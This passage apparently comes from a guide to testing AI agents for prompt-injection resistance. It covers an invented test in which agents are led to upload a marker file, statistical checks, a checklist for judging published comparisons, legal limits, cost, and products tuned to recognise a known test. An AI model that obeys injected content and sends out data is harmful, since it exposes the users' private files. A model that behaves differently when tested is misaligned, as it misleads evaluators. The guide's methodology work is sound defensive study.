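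> On 1 December 2026, on default settings and with one run per variant, agent A (build 4.2) uploaded the marker file under 9 of 20 variants of this attack and agent B (build 7.1) under 2 of 20. If the two were equally vulnerable to attacks of this kind, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 per cent of the time.

These results would not justify calling B safe, or safer in general. Even if B had resisted the attack in all 20 runs, its true failure rate under attacks of this kind could be as high as 14 per cent. If the split had been six to three, the tester could publish the counts but not claim a difference.

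*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces evalstats, free software that does the arithmetic from a spreadsheet with one row per result. It widens the intervals when there are several comparisons and marks products that are statistically tied, so a tester doesn't have to rank one above another.

### Grading a published comparison

Readers can use the same checks on other people's tables. Each row below lists something a report should contain and the claim the report can't support without it.

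| Item in the report | Claim lost if it is missing |
|---|---|
| A plan dated before the first run | The comparison shown is the one the tester set out to make |
| The rule for choosing products | The results describe "leading agents" and not a hand-picked few |
| The product each exploit first broke | The original target's poor result reflects its weakness |
| The number of variants and how they differ | The result applies beyond one exact payload |
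| The effort spent on each product | A product that held would resist someone who adapts the attack |
| Versions, settings, permissions and account tier | The result applies to the product a customer can use |
| The date and order of the runs | The products faced the attack under similar conditions |
| Runs that the payload never reached | "Held" means that the agent resisted |
| Clean runs of the same task | A product that held was working normally |
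| Reference runs on a fixed model | A change over time came from the product and not the test |
| The definition of a break, and the judge's errors for each product | The gap in rates reflects the products and not the scoring |
| Counts for each variant and product | One product breaks more often than another |
| The number of comparisons made | The largest gap is more than luck |
| When each vendor learned of the attack | The results show resistance to an attack the vendors had not seen |
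| Funding and commercial interests | Readers can judge whether the choice of tests favoured someone |

By these standards, LayerX's BioShocking table is strong on only one row, the date each vendor learned of the attack. The test of twelve assistants is strongest on whether the payload arrived.

A missing item doesn't always matter. More general claims need more rows, but proving that a product can be broken takes very few.

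### Terms of service and the law

A vendor's terms of service may forbid automated access, attempts to bypass safeguards, or both. A tester who breaks the terms risks losing the account mid-test. The report should then treat the remaining runs as missing data, because counting them as "held" would reward the vendor for closing the account. If the tester leaves out a vendor because of its terms, the report should say so. Otherwise, a vendor could easily avoid bad results by writing restrictive terms.

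Bug bounty programmes can give permission, but only within their scope. They may also restrict when a researcher can publish, which makes it harder to release the results for all products at the same time.

The legal position varies by country. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people under the main federal computer crime law for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it has no force abroad. Testers planning a large comparison should get legal advice before they start.

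They can also reduce the risk by running tests that harm nobody. AMTSO's draft guidelines rule out real customer records, live accounts and working credentials, and call for planted pages and receiving servers that the tester controls or isolates. A marker file works as well as a stolen password for proving that data left the agent.

Antivirus testers have more support than agent testers. Vendors who formally take part in an antivirus test may not interfere with the use of legally obtained products, and AMTSO promises to defend compliant tests in public. These protections cover only anti-malware products, so agent testers can't rely on them.

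### Cost

The invented comparison needs 800 attack runs plus 20 clean runs of each product, for a total of 880. At four minutes each, they would take about 59 hours if the tester ran them one at a time. A product without a programming interface may need a person to operate it throughout. Subscriptions add to the cost, as Rehberger found with Devin.

The least harmful way to reduce the number of runs is to repeat each variant less often. With five runs of each variant instead of ten, the company's tester would save 400 runs, and A's margin of error would grow only from about 10 points to 12. Halving the number of variants would save as many runs but lose more precision. Clean runs and delivery checks are poor choices to cut, because without them the tester would have missed B's problem entirely.

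Preparation takes time too. According to NIST's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking, CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo, including fixing bugs in its existing scenarios. Testers could share this work by agreeing on one set of pages, tools and scoring rules, though vendors could also recognise a shared set more easily.

### Vendors who recognise the test

A vendor can tune a product to a known test, deliberately or not. The product might recognise the tester's account, the web addresses of the planted pages or the invented company used in every task. AMTSO requires participating antivirus vendors to disclose features that treat test cases differently, such as features triggered by file or folder names that testers are known to use.

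Agent testers can make their tests harder to recognise by paying for ordinary accounts, using new web addresses and writing tasks that resemble customers' work. NIST is trying a related approach in AITE, a new evaluation programme that will start with models that process images as well as text. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, the programme withholds the test data from models before the test. This works best for a first round, because a vendor that hosts its own model may see the questions once the test begins.

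Ordinary security monitoring can have the same effect. Two hundred attempts to make one account upload a private file look like an attack, and the vendor may tighten safeguards for that account alone. If a product's break rate falls during the test while its build number stays the same, the tester can repeat some runs from a fresh account. A higher rate there would suggest that the first account had protection that other customers don't.
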